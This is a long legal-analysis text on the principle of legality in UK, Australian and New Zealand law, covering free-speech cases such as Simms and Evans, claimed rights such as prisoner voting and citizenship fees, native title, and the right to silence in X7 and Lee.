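Ian Simms and Michael O'Brien were serving life sentences for murder, and both said they were innocent. The Court of Appeal had refused them permission to appeal. Each had been receiving visits from a journalist interested in his case. When the prison authorities realised this, they told the journalists to promise not to publish anything from the visits if they wanted to return, and both journalists refused.

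In *Reg. v. Home Secretary, Ex p. Simms* (2000), heard by the House of Lords, the Home Secretary defended what his own lawyer called a "blanket ban" on journalists interviewing prisoners, with rare exceptions, such as for a prisoner who could not read or write. The ban relied on a standing order saying that professional visits by journalists "should in general not be allowed". The Prison Act 1952 gave the Home Secretary only a general power to make rules for managing prisons. Officials feared disorder in prisons and distress to victims' families. Simms was convicted of killing a woman whose mother had objected to the press coverage of his case.

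Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, called freedom of expression "the primary right" in a democracy. He said it helps people fulfil themselves, tests ideas through argument, and exposes mistakes by governments and courts. He added that its value in a particular case must be "measured in specifics". Prisoners could not insist on interviews to publish pornography or hate speech, or even to join a debate about the economy. Simms and O'Brien wanted to show they had been wrongly convicted, and Lord Steyn found it hard to think of a more important use of free speech.

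One of the journalists, Bob Woffinden, listed about 60 cases from the previous ten years in which journalists had played a substantial role in exposing wrongful convictions. The solicitor Gareth Peirce explained that there was no legal aid for investigations, and that more than 90 per cent of applicants to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the Court of Appeal, had no solicitor. She said journalists could do the work, but letters were not enough because few journalists would commit the time and money without first meeting the prisoner.

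The judges ruled for the prisoners. Lord Steyn accepted that the standing order, read literally, gave some support to a complete ban. But he held that the principle of legality applied even without ambiguity, and he read the order as leaving prisoners free to seek interviews about their convictions. The order remained valid, but the Home Secretary's policy was unlawful.

### Free speech or access to justice

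In *Simms*, Lord Steyn described a prisoner's right to try to persuade a journalist to investigate his conviction and publicise the findings, "in an effort to gain access to justice". This is much narrower than a general right to free speech, although lawyers often cite *Simms* as a free speech case. Lord Hoffmann also stressed that the ban affected the use of speech to obtain access to justice, and the prisoners' lawyer had asked for nothing more. A later court could follow *Simms* without accepting that the principle protects speech on any other subject.

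Access to justice does not fully explain the result, though. Unlike John Witham, who could not afford to start a claim, Simms and O'Brien could still apply to the Commission and write to journalists. By the time of the judgment, the Commission had referred O'Brien's case to the Court of Appeal, and he was out on bail. Lord Hobhouse pointed out that neither man had shown he needed another interview, and that Woffinden had already published an article about Simms. The ban was at most an indirect obstacle to reaching the courts. Why the judges took it so seriously is easier to explain if they valued free speech for its own sake.

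Lord Steyn's restrictions also depended heavily on the prison setting. He thought that a prisoner's sentence and the need for discipline outweighed any interest in debating the economy with a journalist, but neither reason applies to people who are free. The most sensible reading is that the principle protects speech generally, and that a prisoner's purpose in speaking affects how much of the right he keeps in prison. *Simms* did not need to decide this, and judges still disagree about whether protection under the principle should vary in degree.

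The prisoners succeeded, although the United States Supreme Court had rejected a similar challenge under a written constitution. In *Pell v Procunier* (1974), it upheld by five to four a Californian ban on face-to-face interviews, largely out of deference to prison officials. Lord Steyn refused to follow that decision because English law required a pressing social need for such a restriction. He also noted that press attention had turned some Californian inmates into prison celebrities and caused severe disciplinary problems, and that nothing suggested those inmates wanted to reopen their convictions.

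A more recent case supports the wider reading. In *Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago v Maharaj* (2023), the Privy Council considered a law against sedition, which can punish people for criticising the government. Singh, who wrote the judgment, recalls that the judges saw much merit in using the principle to limit the offence to people who intend to incite violence or disorder. They offered this only as an opinion, but such a limit would protect political speech that has nothing to do with access to the courts.

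### Annoying the pilgrims

In July 2008 Sydney hosted World Youth Day, a week of Catholic events attended by the Pope. A New South Wales Act allowed the government to make regulations about "the conduct of the public" at the venues, which included the Opera House, railway stations and hundreds of schools and churches. One regulation let police and certain emergency workers order people to stop doing anything that caused "annoyance or inconvenience" to participants. Anyone who disobeyed without a reasonable excuse could be fined.

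Rachel Evans and Amber Pike wanted to protest against the Church's teaching on sex and contraception. They planned to give pilgrims condoms, leaflets and stickers with slogans such as "I am gay! Is that annoying?" Pike also intended to wear a giant condom costume.

In *Evans v State of New South Wales* (2008), the Federal Court of Australia held that the Act did not authorise a ban on annoying people, because such a ban could cover opinions that neither disrupted the event nor interfered with anyone else's freedom. The three judges, who included Robert French, observed that "conduct" can mean anything a person can be seen to do, so without some limit the Act might have allowed a regulation requiring everyone to be silent or to pray. They accepted that lawyers argue about which rights are fundamental, but saw little room for argument about free speech, which they said was not merely residual.

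The rest of the regulation remained valid, including the word "inconvenience". An official can judge objectively whether protesters are blocking a path or making so much noise that pilgrims cannot hear instructions. But annoyance depends on how each person reacts, so a protester told to stop for causing it could not easily have known whether the order was lawful. Pike's costume might have amused some pilgrims, and others might have agreed with her about contraception.

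The regulation failed because the parent Act, which mentioned only conduct, was not clear enough, and not because the word "annoyance" is obscure.

The judges also considered a separate rule against distributing certain articles without permission. The women feared that their leaflets would count as "stationery" and their stickers as "giftware". Although the judges could not say which candles would count as "religious items", they decided that the leaflets were not stationery and the stickers were not giftware, so they had no need to strike down the rule.

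### Preaching in Adelaide

An Adelaide council by-law prohibited people from preaching, canvassing or haranguing on any road without written permission. It also prohibited handing out printed matter. It exempted election leaflets and speeches at a designated Speakers' Corner. Samuel Corneloup, a street preacher, was fined A$250 in 2010.

The council relied on a power to make by-laws for the area's "good rule and government" and for its residents' safety, comfort and convenience. These words refer to speech no more clearly than "the conduct of the public" did in *Evans*. A District Court judge held that they did not authorise the restrictions on preaching and leafleting, but a majority of the High Court of Australia disagreed in *Attorney-General (SA) v Corporation of the City of Adelaide* (2013).

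French, by then Chief Justice, used the principle of legality to narrow the by-law. He read it as covering only communications aimed at both willing and unwilling listeners, so nobody needed a permit to talk privately about religion with someone who was interested. The council also could not refuse permission because it disliked the speaker's opinions. In *Hogan v Hinch* (2011), French had said that the principle favours the reading that does the least harm to free speech consistent with the statutory scheme. He thought his reading of the by-law met that standard, and that the council's power was wide enough to support the by-law on that reading.

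The by-law differed from the annoyance rule in *Evans* mainly because it regulated where and how people spoke, whatever they said. Someone touting for business needed permission just as a preacher did. The annoyance rule depended on listeners' reactions, so it could apply to an opinion simply because they disliked it. French could also read the by-law narrowly enough to find it acceptable, whereas the judges in *Evans* had found no "intelligible boundary" that would let them save the annoyance rule.

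The council's responsibility for roads was also relevant. French treated public advocacy on roads as an ordinary municipal concern, and thought a council could reasonably protect passers-by who did not want to be preached at. Another part of the legislation expressly allowed by-laws about "soliciting for religious or charitable purposes" on roads. The state did not rely on that provision to support the by-law, but the provision suggests that Parliament expected councils to control at least some religious speech in the street.

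The decision is still hard to reconcile with the strict test in *Coco*. In some ways the by-law restricted more speech than the Sydney regulation, which applied only in designated areas, for a short period, and after an official had told someone to stop. In Adelaide, preachers needed permission before they started, on any road and at any time of year. A power to provide for "convenience" hardly shows that Parliament had considered free speech and decided to restrict it.

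Meagher and Groves, in *The Common Law Principle of Legality and Secondary Legislation* (2016), would apply the strict test to the parent Act in cases like this, but describe Australian law on the point as "equivocal, if not contested". French's approach was less demanding. Once he had read the by-law in a way that limited the harm to speech, he accepted that a general power was enough to authorise the by-law.

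### Offensive letters

In *Monis v The Queen* (2013), the High Court of Australia could not use the principle of legality to strike down the restriction on expression because it was in an Act of Parliament. The Criminal Code made it an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years, to use the post in a way that reasonable people would regard as "menacing, harassing or offensive". According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Monis v the Queen; Doudis v the Queen*, prosecutors charged Man Haron Monis with twelve counts for letters and one recording allegedly sent to relatives of dead Australian soldiers.

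"Offensive" could cover many things sent by post, including a rude letter to a politician. The judges read the word more narrowly, and Justices Crennan, Kiefel and Bell limited it to communications likely to have a serious effect on the recipient's emotional well-being, so causing mild offence was not a crime. Chen includes *Monis* among nine cases that best illustrate how the court used the principle while French was chief justice. But the principle could not protect Monis if his letters were seriously offensive, because Parliament had clearly decided to punish people for sending such material. He needed to rely on the Constitution to defeat the offence altogether.

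### The constitutional freedom

The Australian Constitution does not expressly protect free speech, but the High Court has inferred a freedom of political communication from the provisions on elections and referendums, because voters cannot choose properly unless they can discuss government and politics. A law may restrict this discussion only if it serves a legitimate purpose by means that are suitable and compatible with representative government.

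The common law freedom covers more subjects than the constitutional freedom, since it can protect a sermon or a novel that has nothing to do with politics. But it is weaker. In the High Court of Australia's Adelaide judgment, French explained that the common law freedom affects how courts interpret legislation but does not limit what parliaments may enact. A law that breaches the constitutional freedom is invalid, however clearly it is worded.

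| Case | Words at issue | Result under the principle of legality | Result under the Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evans* | "annoyance" | Rule invalid because the Act did not authorise it | Not decided |
| *City of Adelaide* | "preach, canvass, harangue" | By-law read narrowly and upheld | By-law valid |
| *Monis* | "offensive" | Offence read narrowly | Judges divided equally, so the offence survived |

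Courts interpret a law before deciding whether it is constitutional. In *Evans*, the annoyance rule was already invalid under state law, so the judges did not need to consider whether it also breached the Constitution.

The High Court decided *City of Adelaide* and *Monis* on the same day in February 2013. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Provision penalising offensive postal communications not an unconstitutional burden on political communication* reports that the six judges in *Monis* split evenly. French, Hayne and Heydon considered the offence invalid. Hayne did not think making public debate more civil was a legitimate reason to restrict political communication. Crennan, Kiefel and Bell upheld the offence as a way to protect people from seriously offensive material sent to them personally. Because the court was evenly divided, the lower court's decision upholding the offence stood.

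A narrow reading can therefore help the government as well as the speaker. It leaves people free to send mildly offensive letters, and it makes the offence easier to defend under the Constitution because the offence then restricts less political communication.

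## Claims that courts have refused, left open or newly accepted

In most cases on speech, property and access to the courts, the judges accepted that the right was fundamental and argued about what the statute authorised. Other claimants have had to persuade judges that the law recognised their right at all. Some failed, some still have no clear answer, and a few won protection that earlier courts would have denied them.

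### Prisoners and the independence referendum

In September 2014 Scotland voted on whether to leave the United Kingdom. An Act of the Scottish Parliament let people aged sixteen and seventeen vote in the referendum but excluded convicted prisoners. Two men serving sentences for very serious crimes challenged the exclusion in the UK Supreme Court in *Moohan and another (Appellants) v The Lord Advocate (Respondent)* (2014). The judges dismissed the appeal on the day of the hearing and gave reasons five months later.

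Public Law for Everyone's *Moohan* (2014) explains that the judges concentrated on the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled against Britain's blanket ban on prisoners voting in parliamentary elections. But the Convention protects voting "in the choice of the legislature", and five of the seven judges held that this did not cover a referendum. The prisoners also argued that the common law now recognised a right of universal and equal suffrage.

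Lord Hodge called the vote "a basic or constitutional right" but held that it was not a common law right. Statutes had regulated the vote since the fifteenth century and extended it since 1832. The Representation of the People Act 1983 barred convicted prisoners from voting, so a common law right to universal suffrage would have contradicted it. He thought judges should not use the common law to supplement or override Parliament's rules on who may vote. He left open only what judges might do if a parliamentary majority tried to keep itself in power by restricting the vote.

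The Scottish Act plainly excluded the prisoners in *Moohan* from voting, so they could not rely on a narrow reading of vague words. They needed a right strong enough to invalidate the Act, which the principle of legality does not provide. The case therefore does not settle what should happen if a minister uses a general power to make voting harder for people who already have the vote.

In 2019, ten English areas tested a minister's scheme requiring voters to show identification at local elections. In *R (Coughlan) v Minister for the Cabinet Office* (2022), the Supreme Court upheld the scheme because it found the minister's power clear. Morón (2023), in *Presumptions of Legislative Intent in R (Coughlan) v Minister for the Cabinet Office*, argues that the judges should first have asked whether the power needed a restrictive reading. *Darwall*, the Dartmoor camping case, is open to the same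 criticism.

### Damages for opened letters

Lord Hodge took his description of the vote partly from *Watkins*, in which prison officers had opened a prisoner's correspondence with his lawyers in breach of the prison rules. The prisoner, Watkins, sued for misfeasance in public office, a tort that covers deliberate abuse of official power. According to the legal database Casemine, the trial judge found that three officers had acted in bad faith but dismissed the claim because Watkins had suffered no financial loss or recognised injury.

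In *Watkins v. United Kingdom (Home Office)* (2006), the House of Lords reversed a Court of Appeal decision that had awarded Watkins £5 against each of three officers. The Court of Appeal had held that he did not have to prove any loss, because the officers had violated his constitutional right to reach the courts and consult a lawyer in confidence.

They also declined to follow *Ashby v White*, an eighteenth-century case in which Chief Justice Holt allowed a man to sue over the denial of his vote without proving loss. Lord Rodger thought the term "constitutional right" worked well enough in statutory interpretation but was too imprecise to decide who could claim damages. Stevens (2006), in *Rights in The House of Lords*, wondered whether Watkins had used the right argument, since opening someone else's letter is surely a tort whoever does it.

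Watkins did not need the principle of legality to narrow the prison rules, because they already forbade what the officers did. If a rule had let officers read his legal letters freely, he could have relied on the principle to challenge it.

### Evidence for a trial that could end in execution

In *Elgizouli*, a mother wanted to stop the British government from helping the United States to prosecute her son, El Shafee El Sheikh. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Elgizouli v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020) describes him as an alleged member of a group of terrorists involved in murdering American and British citizens in Syria. British prosecutors thought they had too little evidence to try him themselves. In June 2018 the Home Secretary agreed to give the Americans evidence without the usual assurance that they would not use it to seek the death penalty. He feared that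 if he insisted on the assurance, they might send El Sheikh to Guantanamo Bay instead.

Lord Kerr would have held that the common law forbids the government to help with a foreign trial that could end in execution. The Bill of Rights 1689 prohibits cruel and unusual punishments, and he thought the death penalty was now indisputably one. Parliament had abolished hanging for murder in 1965 and had refused ever since to bring it back. The Privy Council had also held that the common law could stop an execution after a long delay.

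His best argument was that Britain would not extradite a person to face a possible death sentence without an assurance, so it was inconsistent to send evidence that might lead to that sentence. He allowed an exception where sharing information was urgently necessary to save lives or protect national security.

The majority of the UK Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Reed said that judges develop the common law in small steps from established principles, and that the Bill of Rights concerned punishments inflicted by the Crown, not by another country. In response to the argument from extradition, Lord Carnwath said that the rule against extraditing people to face the death penalty came from the European Court of Human Rights, and that English judges might not have reached it by themselves. He noted that the common law had never objected to the death penalty as such. The common law once required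 hanging for the theft of anything worth more than a shilling (Oxford Law Blogs, *The end of the death penalty under common law*, 2021).

Lord Kerr thought the law should keep up with society's values, which had plainly changed on the death penalty. But his opponents could accept this and still think that Parliament should decide what help to give foreign prosecutors. Parliament had legislated on a related point only a year before. It required ministers to seek assurances in some agreements about intercepted communications, but did not require them to refuse an agreement if they failed to get an assurance.

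The case is only indirectly about the principle of legality. The Home Secretary was using a prerogative power, which the Crown holds without a statute, so there were no statutory words to read narrowly. Lord Reed described the right to life in this setting as a "value" that makes judges examine a decision more closely, an approach called heightened scrutiny.

El Sheikh's mother won anyway, because the Home Secretary had not considered the Data Protection Act 2018 before sending her son's personal data abroad. The United States later promised not to seek the death penalty, and El Sheikh received a life sentence.

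### A child's citizenship fee

O was born in Britain in July 2007 and had never left. Under the British Nationality Act 1981, a child who is born in the country and spends her first ten years there is "entitled" to register as a citizen if she applies. The fee was £973. O's mother, a single parent on benefits, could raise only £386. That would have covered the cost of processing the form, but the Home Office would not consider the application without the full fee. The fee for a child rose to £1,012 in April 2018, with no waiver for those who could not pay.

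The UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (O) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2022) concerned the fee for registering a child as a British citizen. The facts resemble those in *UNISON*, which concerned employment tribunal fees. Nobody disputed that many families could not afford the registration fee, and the first judge had found that a significant number of children could pay it only if their families made unreasonable sacrifices. But the child's lawyers accepted that the case did not concern a fundamental common law right.

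After that concession, they could get little help from *UNISON*. The judges did not have to presume that Parliament had protected O's ability to register, or ask whether the fee restricted it more than necessary. Lord Hodge interpreted the fee power in the ordinary way and quoted Laws J's warning in *Lightfoot* that courts should keep the special class of constitutional rights narrow.

O also argued from *UNISON* that regulations made under one Act should not cut down rights given by a different Act. This rule came from the 1997 case *JCWI*, in which the government had removed benefits from many asylum seekers. The Court of Appeal held by two to one that ministers could not make genuine refugees choose between destitution and giving up their claims. Lord Justice Simon Brown quoted an 1803 judgment that "the law of humanity" required relief for poor foreigners.

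Lord Hodge treated the rule in *JCWI* as a presumption whose weight depends on the rights at stake. He found that it could not help O because the Immigration Act 2014 gave the Home Secretary sufficient authority to set the fee. That Act let the Home Secretary charge more than the cost of handling an application, taking account of the benefits of citizenship and the expense of running the rest of the immigration system. It allowed fee waivers but did not require them. The 1981 Act had made payment a condition of registration from the beginning. All five judges upheld the fee.

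Without the concession, the government would probably still have won, but it would have had a harder case to answer. O's lawyers could have argued that a power to charge more than cost does not authorise a fee that many children cannot afford, because wealthier applicants could still have subsidised the system while poorer ones had a waiver. But the 2014 Act had much more detailed provisions on setting fees than the Act in *UNISON*, and O kept her entitlement for life, so she could apply once she had the money.

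The Legal Action Group criticises the Supreme Court for rejecting an opportunity to recognise citizenship as a fundamental status, and treats *R (O)* and *Elgizouli* as part of a retreat from decisions such as *Osborn* and *UNISON*. Given the concession, *R (O)* is weak evidence of a retreat on citizenship. Ziegler's criticism in *British Citizenship* (2022) is harder to answer. He points out that the judgment makes a child's entitlement depend on whether someone can pay for it.

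### Privacy in Australia

Australian claimants have struggled to show that the common law recognises any right to privacy. In 2001 the High Court left open whether people could sue for an invasion of privacy. Although the police in *Coco* were secretly recording conversations, the judges protected the occupier's right to keep people out. That right would not have helped Coco if officers had planted the device somewhere they could lawfully go.

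In *WBM v Chief Commissioner of Police* (2012), a man convicted of a child pornography offence challenged his inclusion on Victoria's sex offender register. Registration required him to report personal details to the police, and he relied on privacy to argue for a narrower reading of the Act. The Victorian Court of Appeal ruled against him, and the case did not establish privacy as a fundamental common law right.

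In *DPP v Kaba* (2014), police in Melbourne stopped a car for a random check and kept asking a passenger for his name and address after he refused to give them. Justice Bell considered this an interference with the passenger's rights to privacy and freedom of movement under Victoria's human rights statute, the Charter.

Chen reports that Bell also saw "reason to think" that the principle of legality covers the rights in the Charter, but did not decide the point. Privacy, which is one of those rights, might then qualify because Parliament had listed it, even if the common law did not recognise it. Chen sees little use in this, because the Charter already requires courts to interpret legislation compatibly with its rights where possible.

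### Rights that Parliament created

Bell relied on *Buck v Comcare* (1996), the leading Australian case on statutory rights. Under a federal Act, an injured worker who failed to attend a medical examination could temporarily lose compensation. Justice Finn of the Federal Court accepted that the right to compensation was not among the common law rights that courts had traditionally protected, but he thought judges should still favour the worker where Parliament's intention was in doubt. He said that in "an age of statutes", legislation provides what people need to live more often than the common law does.

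His remarks were not necessary to the decision, but later judges applied them. In *Australian Postal Corporation v Sinnaiah* (2013), a person claiming compensation for several injuries failed to undertake rehabilitation for one. Three Federal Court judges refused to read the Act as suspending compensation for all the injuries. In *Anglican Care* (2015), the same court protected workers' existing entitlement to build up leave while receiving compensation, although a later Act had restricted it.

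The New South Wales Court of Appeal was more cautious in *Elliott* (2018), where a commercial fisherman argued that new quotas reduced his rights under a fisheries Act. The court did not rule out applying the principle to statutory rights, but thought it would have only a "muted" effect because rights created by statute are always liable to change by statute. The High Court has not decided the question.

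In 2019 Chen argued that the principle should not extend to statutory rights generally. The principle is supposed to work because legislators know about it and choose their words accordingly, but they cannot do that without knowing which rights judges will protect, and there could be hundreds or thousands of candidates. A Queensland judge dismissed a tenant's statutory right to resist paying land tax as not significant enough, without explaining why.

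He also objects that Parliament often limits a right in the Act that creates it. In *Buck* and *Sinnaiah*, the duties to attend an examination or undertake rehabilitation were part of the compensation scheme. It is odd to presume that Parliament wanted to protect a benefit from conditions it had attached to that benefit. This argument is weaker where a later Act takes away something people already have, as in *Anglican Care*.

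Chen argues that courts do not need the principle to protect statutory rights from later Acts. They already presume that a later Act does not repeal an earlier one without saying so, and the test for overcoming that presumption is about as strict. He accepts that the principle already covers some statutory rights, because the older presumption protecting property can apply to a patent, which exists only because of legislation. He therefore opposes a general extension, but does not claim that only common law rights can receive protection.

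### Native title after Mabo

The common law recognises native title, but the title comes from the traditional laws and customs of the people who hold it, not from English common law or a statute. Justice Brennan explained this in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), where the High Court of Australia held by six to one that the Meriam people's rights to the Murray Islands, in the Torres Strait, had survived British annexation.

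The islanders nearly lost before the court reached that question. In 1985 Queensland passed an Act declaring that the islands had belonged to the Crown, free of any other claims, since annexation. Those words were clear enough to extinguish native title, so an interpretive presumption could not protect it. The islanders could continue their case only because the High Court held in 1988, by four to three, that the Act conflicted with the federal Racial Discrimination Act.

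The rule that native title can be extinguished only by a clear and plain intention sounds much like the principle of legality, but it can be easier to satisfy. In *Fejo v Northern Territory* (1998), the High Court held that a grant of freehold, the fullest form of land ownership, extinguishes native title completely because the two sets of rights are inconsistent. It does not matter whether anyone considered the right being taken away, although that did matter in *Coco*.

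Courts have protected native title more strongly against regulation. In *Akiba v Commonwealth* (2013), the High Court held that laws against commercial fishing without a licence had not extinguished Torres Strait Islanders' right to take fish for sale, although the islanders had to comply with the licensing rules.

Native title is also a problem for Chen's argument about warning legislators. A colonial parliament could not have known that judges would recognise native title in 1992, yet courts apply the test to its Acts. If lack of notice rules out protection for workers' compensation, it is hard to see why it does not rule out protection for native title too. A better reason for treating the two differently is that the Meriam people held their land long before any Australian parliament existed.

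### The Treaty of Waitangi

The British Crown and many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. New Zealand courts have traditionally refused to enforce it directly unless a statute makes it part of domestic law. Many modern Acts instead refer to the Treaty's principles, which include a duty on the Crown and Māori to act in good faith towards each other.

In *Trans-Tasman Resources v Taranaki-Whanganui Conservation Board* (2021), a company wanted to mine iron sand from the seabed off the North Island. The Act on marine consents listed particular ways of respecting the Crown's Treaty responsibilities, and the company argued that decision-makers did not have to do more than the list required. The Supreme Court of New Zealand rejected that argument and held that the company's consents could not stand. It said courts should interpret Treaty clauses generously, and should not conclude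 that Parliament meant to limit respect for Treaty principles unless Parliament made that intention quite clear.

*Trans-Tasman* is better understood as establishing a presumption related to the principle of legality than as adding the Treaty to the list of fundamental common law rights. Both the presumption and the principle require a statute to be clear before it can displace something important. But the judges in *Trans-Tasman* were interpreting a clause in which Parliament had mentioned the Treaty, and they were protecting principles that guide official decisions rather than a right belonging to one person.

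### Whether a statutory origin rules a right out

One explanation for these results is that the principle of legality protects common law rights but not rights that Parliament created. This fits what Lord Hodge said about the vote and citizenship, and the judges' doubts in *Elliott*, but it fits the other cases less well.

| Claimed right or principle | Where it comes from | Position |
|---|---|---|
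| Prisoner's vote | Statute | No common law right |
| Registering as a citizen | Statute | Not treated as fundamental, after a concession |
| Keeping citizenship | Statute | Principle of legality applied |
| Workers' compensation | Statute | Some protection; High Court yet to decide |
| Patent already granted | Statute | Protected as property |
| No British help with a capital trial abroad | Claimed under the common law | Refused |
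| Privacy | Disputed | Unsettled |
| Native title | Indigenous law and custom | Clear and plain intention required |
| Treaty of Waitangi principles | Treaty, through statutes | Related presumption |

Citizenship is the best test of whether a right's statutory origin excludes it from the principle of legality, because the same Act governs both gaining and losing citizenship. O could not use the principle to challenge the cost of registering. But vLex's *R (N3) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* records that, under the principle, the power to remove citizenship is to be interpreted in a way that respects individual rights. If a statutory origin were enough to exclude a right, someone losing citizenship could not rely on the principle either.

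In *Elgizouli*, Lord Kerr based his proposed rule on the common law, but the majority refused to recognise it. Even in *R (O)*, Lord Hodge left open the possibility that the principle of legality could apply where a statute "declares" a fundamental or constitutional right.

It makes more sense to ask whether the claimant already has something that the government wants to take away. A citizen facing the loss of citizenship does, and so does a patent owner. O was not yet a citizen, convicted prisoners already could not vote, and El Sheikh's mother wanted a new limit on the government's powers. Lord Hodge made a similar distinction when he said that O's case concerned a procedure for acquiring citizenship, not a "vested right".

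That distinction explains more of the results, but it depends on how one describes the right. O was not a citizen, but she was entitled to register as one, and the fee stopped her from doing so. The workers in *UNISON* also had statutory employment rights, and the Supreme Court protected their ability to enforce them. They could rely on the undisputed right of access to the courts, while O had to rely on the importance of citizenship itself.

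## Australia: protecting principles as well as rights

Most claimants under the principle of legality say that a statute would take away one of their own rights, as James Minahan did when he claimed a right to come home. But the sentence that Justice O'Connor quoted from *Maxwell* also covered "fundamental principles" and "the general system of law". Australian judges have used the last phrase to protect features of the legal system that belong to no individual, such as the way the state proves a crime. Chen therefore says that the presumption protects three things, namely rights, principles and the general system of law.

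Someone with a personal stake still has to bring the case, but they can win without showing that the statute takes away a particular right. This helps when Parliament has already removed the most obvious right.

### X7 and the questions after charge

In November 2010 the Australian Federal Police arrested a man whom the courts call X7 and charged him with conspiracies to import drugs, to traffic in them and to deal with the proceeds. While he was in custody, the Australian Crime Commission, a federal body that investigates organised crime, summoned him to a private examination. On the first day he answered questions about the alleged offences. On the second day he had a lawyer and refused to answer. The examiner told him that he would face a further charge for refusing, an offence that carried up to five years in prison.

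*X7 v Australian Crime Commission* (2013) concerned the Australian Crime Commission Act 2002, which let an examiner summon "a person" and required that person to answer questions. X7 accepted that the Act had generally removed the privilege against self-incrimination, but argued that the privilege survived once the police had laid charges. In the High Court of Australia, three of the five judges who heard the case held that the examiner could not question him about those charges.

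Justices Hayne and Bell jointly relied on two linked ideas from the *Caltex* case. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and under the "companion rule" nobody can make an accused person testify to having committed the offence. Together they form the companion principle that the prosecution must prove its case without compelling the accused to help. Hayne and Bell said that the rule in *Potter v Minahan* is "not confined to legislation which may affect rights". It applied here because compulsory questioning would change "a defining characteristic of the criminal justice system". Justice Kiefel agreed and called the companion principle fundamental.

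The privilege lets a person refuse to answer a particular question. The companion principle describes how the state must convict someone, from the police investigation to the verdict. An Act can therefore remove the privilege to help investigators learn about organised crime without showing that Parliament also wanted to change the position of people awaiting trial.

The government's best answer was that nobody involved in prosecuting X7 would learn what he had said. The examiner had barred police and prosecutors working on his case from receiving the record, and the Act prevented the use of his answers as evidence against him. Hayne and Bell thought the questioning would damage his defence anyway. An accused person is normally free to see how strong the prosecution's evidence is before deciding what to dispute. Suppose X7 had admitted to the examiner that he rented a warehouse, and at trial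 an unreliable witness said the same thing. His lawyer could not suggest that the witness was wrong if X7 had instructed the lawyer that the witness was right.

A client who has told his lawyer the truth is already in that position, so this harm is easy to overstate. But he can choose what to tell his lawyer, and when. An examiner can make him commit to an account before he has seen the evidence, and lying to the examiner is an offence.

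The companion principle is not especially old. Hayne and Bell acknowledged that an English case fully established the prosecution's burden of proof only in 1935, and that accused people could not give evidence at their own trials until the late nineteenth century. Federal legislation did not require police to caution suspects until 1991. On this view, a feature of the legal system can become fundamental through gradual change, including change made by statute.

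### The argument for allowing the questions

Chief Justice French and Justice Crennan dissented. They accepted that the presumption applied but thought the Act was clear enough to displace it. It required an examiner to restrict publication of the evidence if publication might prejudice the fair trial of a person "who has been, or may be, charged". Parliament would have had less reason to mention people already charged if examiners could never question them about their charges. Hayne and Bell replied that these words were also general. The words could cover a witness already facing charges but did not expressly deal with that case, and they would still be useful for protecting suspects not yet charged when examined.

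The history of the Act also supported the dissenting judges. Under the original 1984 Act, a person facing a charge could refuse to give incriminating answers about that offence. Parliament repealed this protection in 2001. Hayne and Bell gave the change little weight because the earlier legislation dealt with a different body. That reason is not very convincing, since the 1984 Act had itself become the 2002 Act, with a new name and a new agency. Still, the official explanations that French and Crennan quoted were mostly about letting prosecutors use evidence found through a witness's answers. They contained no statement that examiners would start questioning people about their pending charges.

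The two sides also disagreed about whether the Commission needed the power. The Commission could use compulsory examinations only where ordinary police methods were unlikely to be effective. Hayne and Bell took "effective" to mean good enough to support a charge, so once the police had charged somebody, the power was no longer needed. French and Crennan pointed out that the Commission investigates groups, and that charging one member should not prevent it from asking him about the others. But all three charges against X7 were for conspiracy, so questions about his associates would often have been about the charges too.

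Legislatures have often changed the accusatorial system, in which the prosecution must prove its accusation and the accused need not answer it. Bankrupts and company officers have long had to answer questions about suspected fraud, and several Australian states require defendants to give notice before trial if they intend to rely on an alibi. Hayne and Bell took these examples to show that Parliament knew how to make such changes directly. French and Crennan saw them as evidence that the content of the right to silence has never been fixed.

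Both sides cited *Hammond v Commonwealth* (1982), in which the High Court had stopped a royal commission from questioning a man about a conspiracy for which he was awaiting trial. French and Crennan thought *Hammond* was different because the police investigating the man were going to be in the room. Hayne and Bell thought the questioning itself had been the problem.

### The first Lee case

Less than four months later, the High Court of Australia decided *Lee v New South Wales Crime Commission* (2013). Jason Lee and his son Seong Won Lee faced drug and firearms charges. The Commission, a state agency separate from the one in *X7*, wanted them examined under the Criminal Assets Recovery Act 1990. That Act lets the state confiscate property if a court finds it "more probable than not" that a person engaged in serious crime, even if nobody has been convicted.

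Like X7, the Lees would have had to answer questions that overlapped with the charges against them, and prosecutors could not have used the answers as evidence at their trial. The first judge refused to order the examination because of the risk to the criminal proceedings. The New South Wales Court of Appeal disagreed, and the High Court upheld the appeal court's decision by four to three.

Dziedzic notes in *Digging Down to the Principle of Legality* that all seven judges accepted that the right to silence attracted the principle of legality, but they divided over whether the Act was clear enough to override it. The majority thought the Act was designed to let confiscation and criminal proceedings run at the same time, which delaying every examination until after the trial would have interfered with. The Lees would also be questioned before a court, which could control the questions and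 protect their trial, whereas an official had examined X7.

These are real differences, but the second does not answer the main argument in *X7*. If a man has to plan his defence around answers he has already given under compulsion, it hardly matters whether he gave them in a courtroom or an office. The three dissenters, Hayne, Kiefel and Bell, had made up the whole majority in *X7*. They said that the danger came from holding the examination at all, not from any improper question. Hayne complained that only "the composition of the Bench" had changed since *X7*.

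French and Crennan, who had dissented in *X7*, were in the majority in the later case with Justices Gageler and Keane, who had not sat in *X7*. Chen traces a wider division on the court to the arrival of Gageler and Keane, who were more willing than some of their colleagues to consider a statute's objects when deciding whether it had displaced the presumption.

### A wider reach and a weaker effect

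Gageler and Keane described the principle's reach more broadly than almost any judge before them. In a passage reproduced in Go To Court's *Common law presumptions and the principle of legality*, they said that it "extends to the protection of fundamental principles and systemic values" and is not limited to rights that are "hard-edged", long-standing or enforceable at common law. A claimant can therefore rely on something as general as the accusatorial nature of criminal justice, without having to show that it is an enforceable right.

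They also said that the presumption can have only "limited application" in protecting a right when one of the statute's objects is to restrict that right. Judges gain little from presuming "against the very thing the legislature sets out to achieve". For example, an Act written to make suspects answer questions is bound to interfere with their right to silence, and a judge who resisted this at every step would prevent the Act from working.

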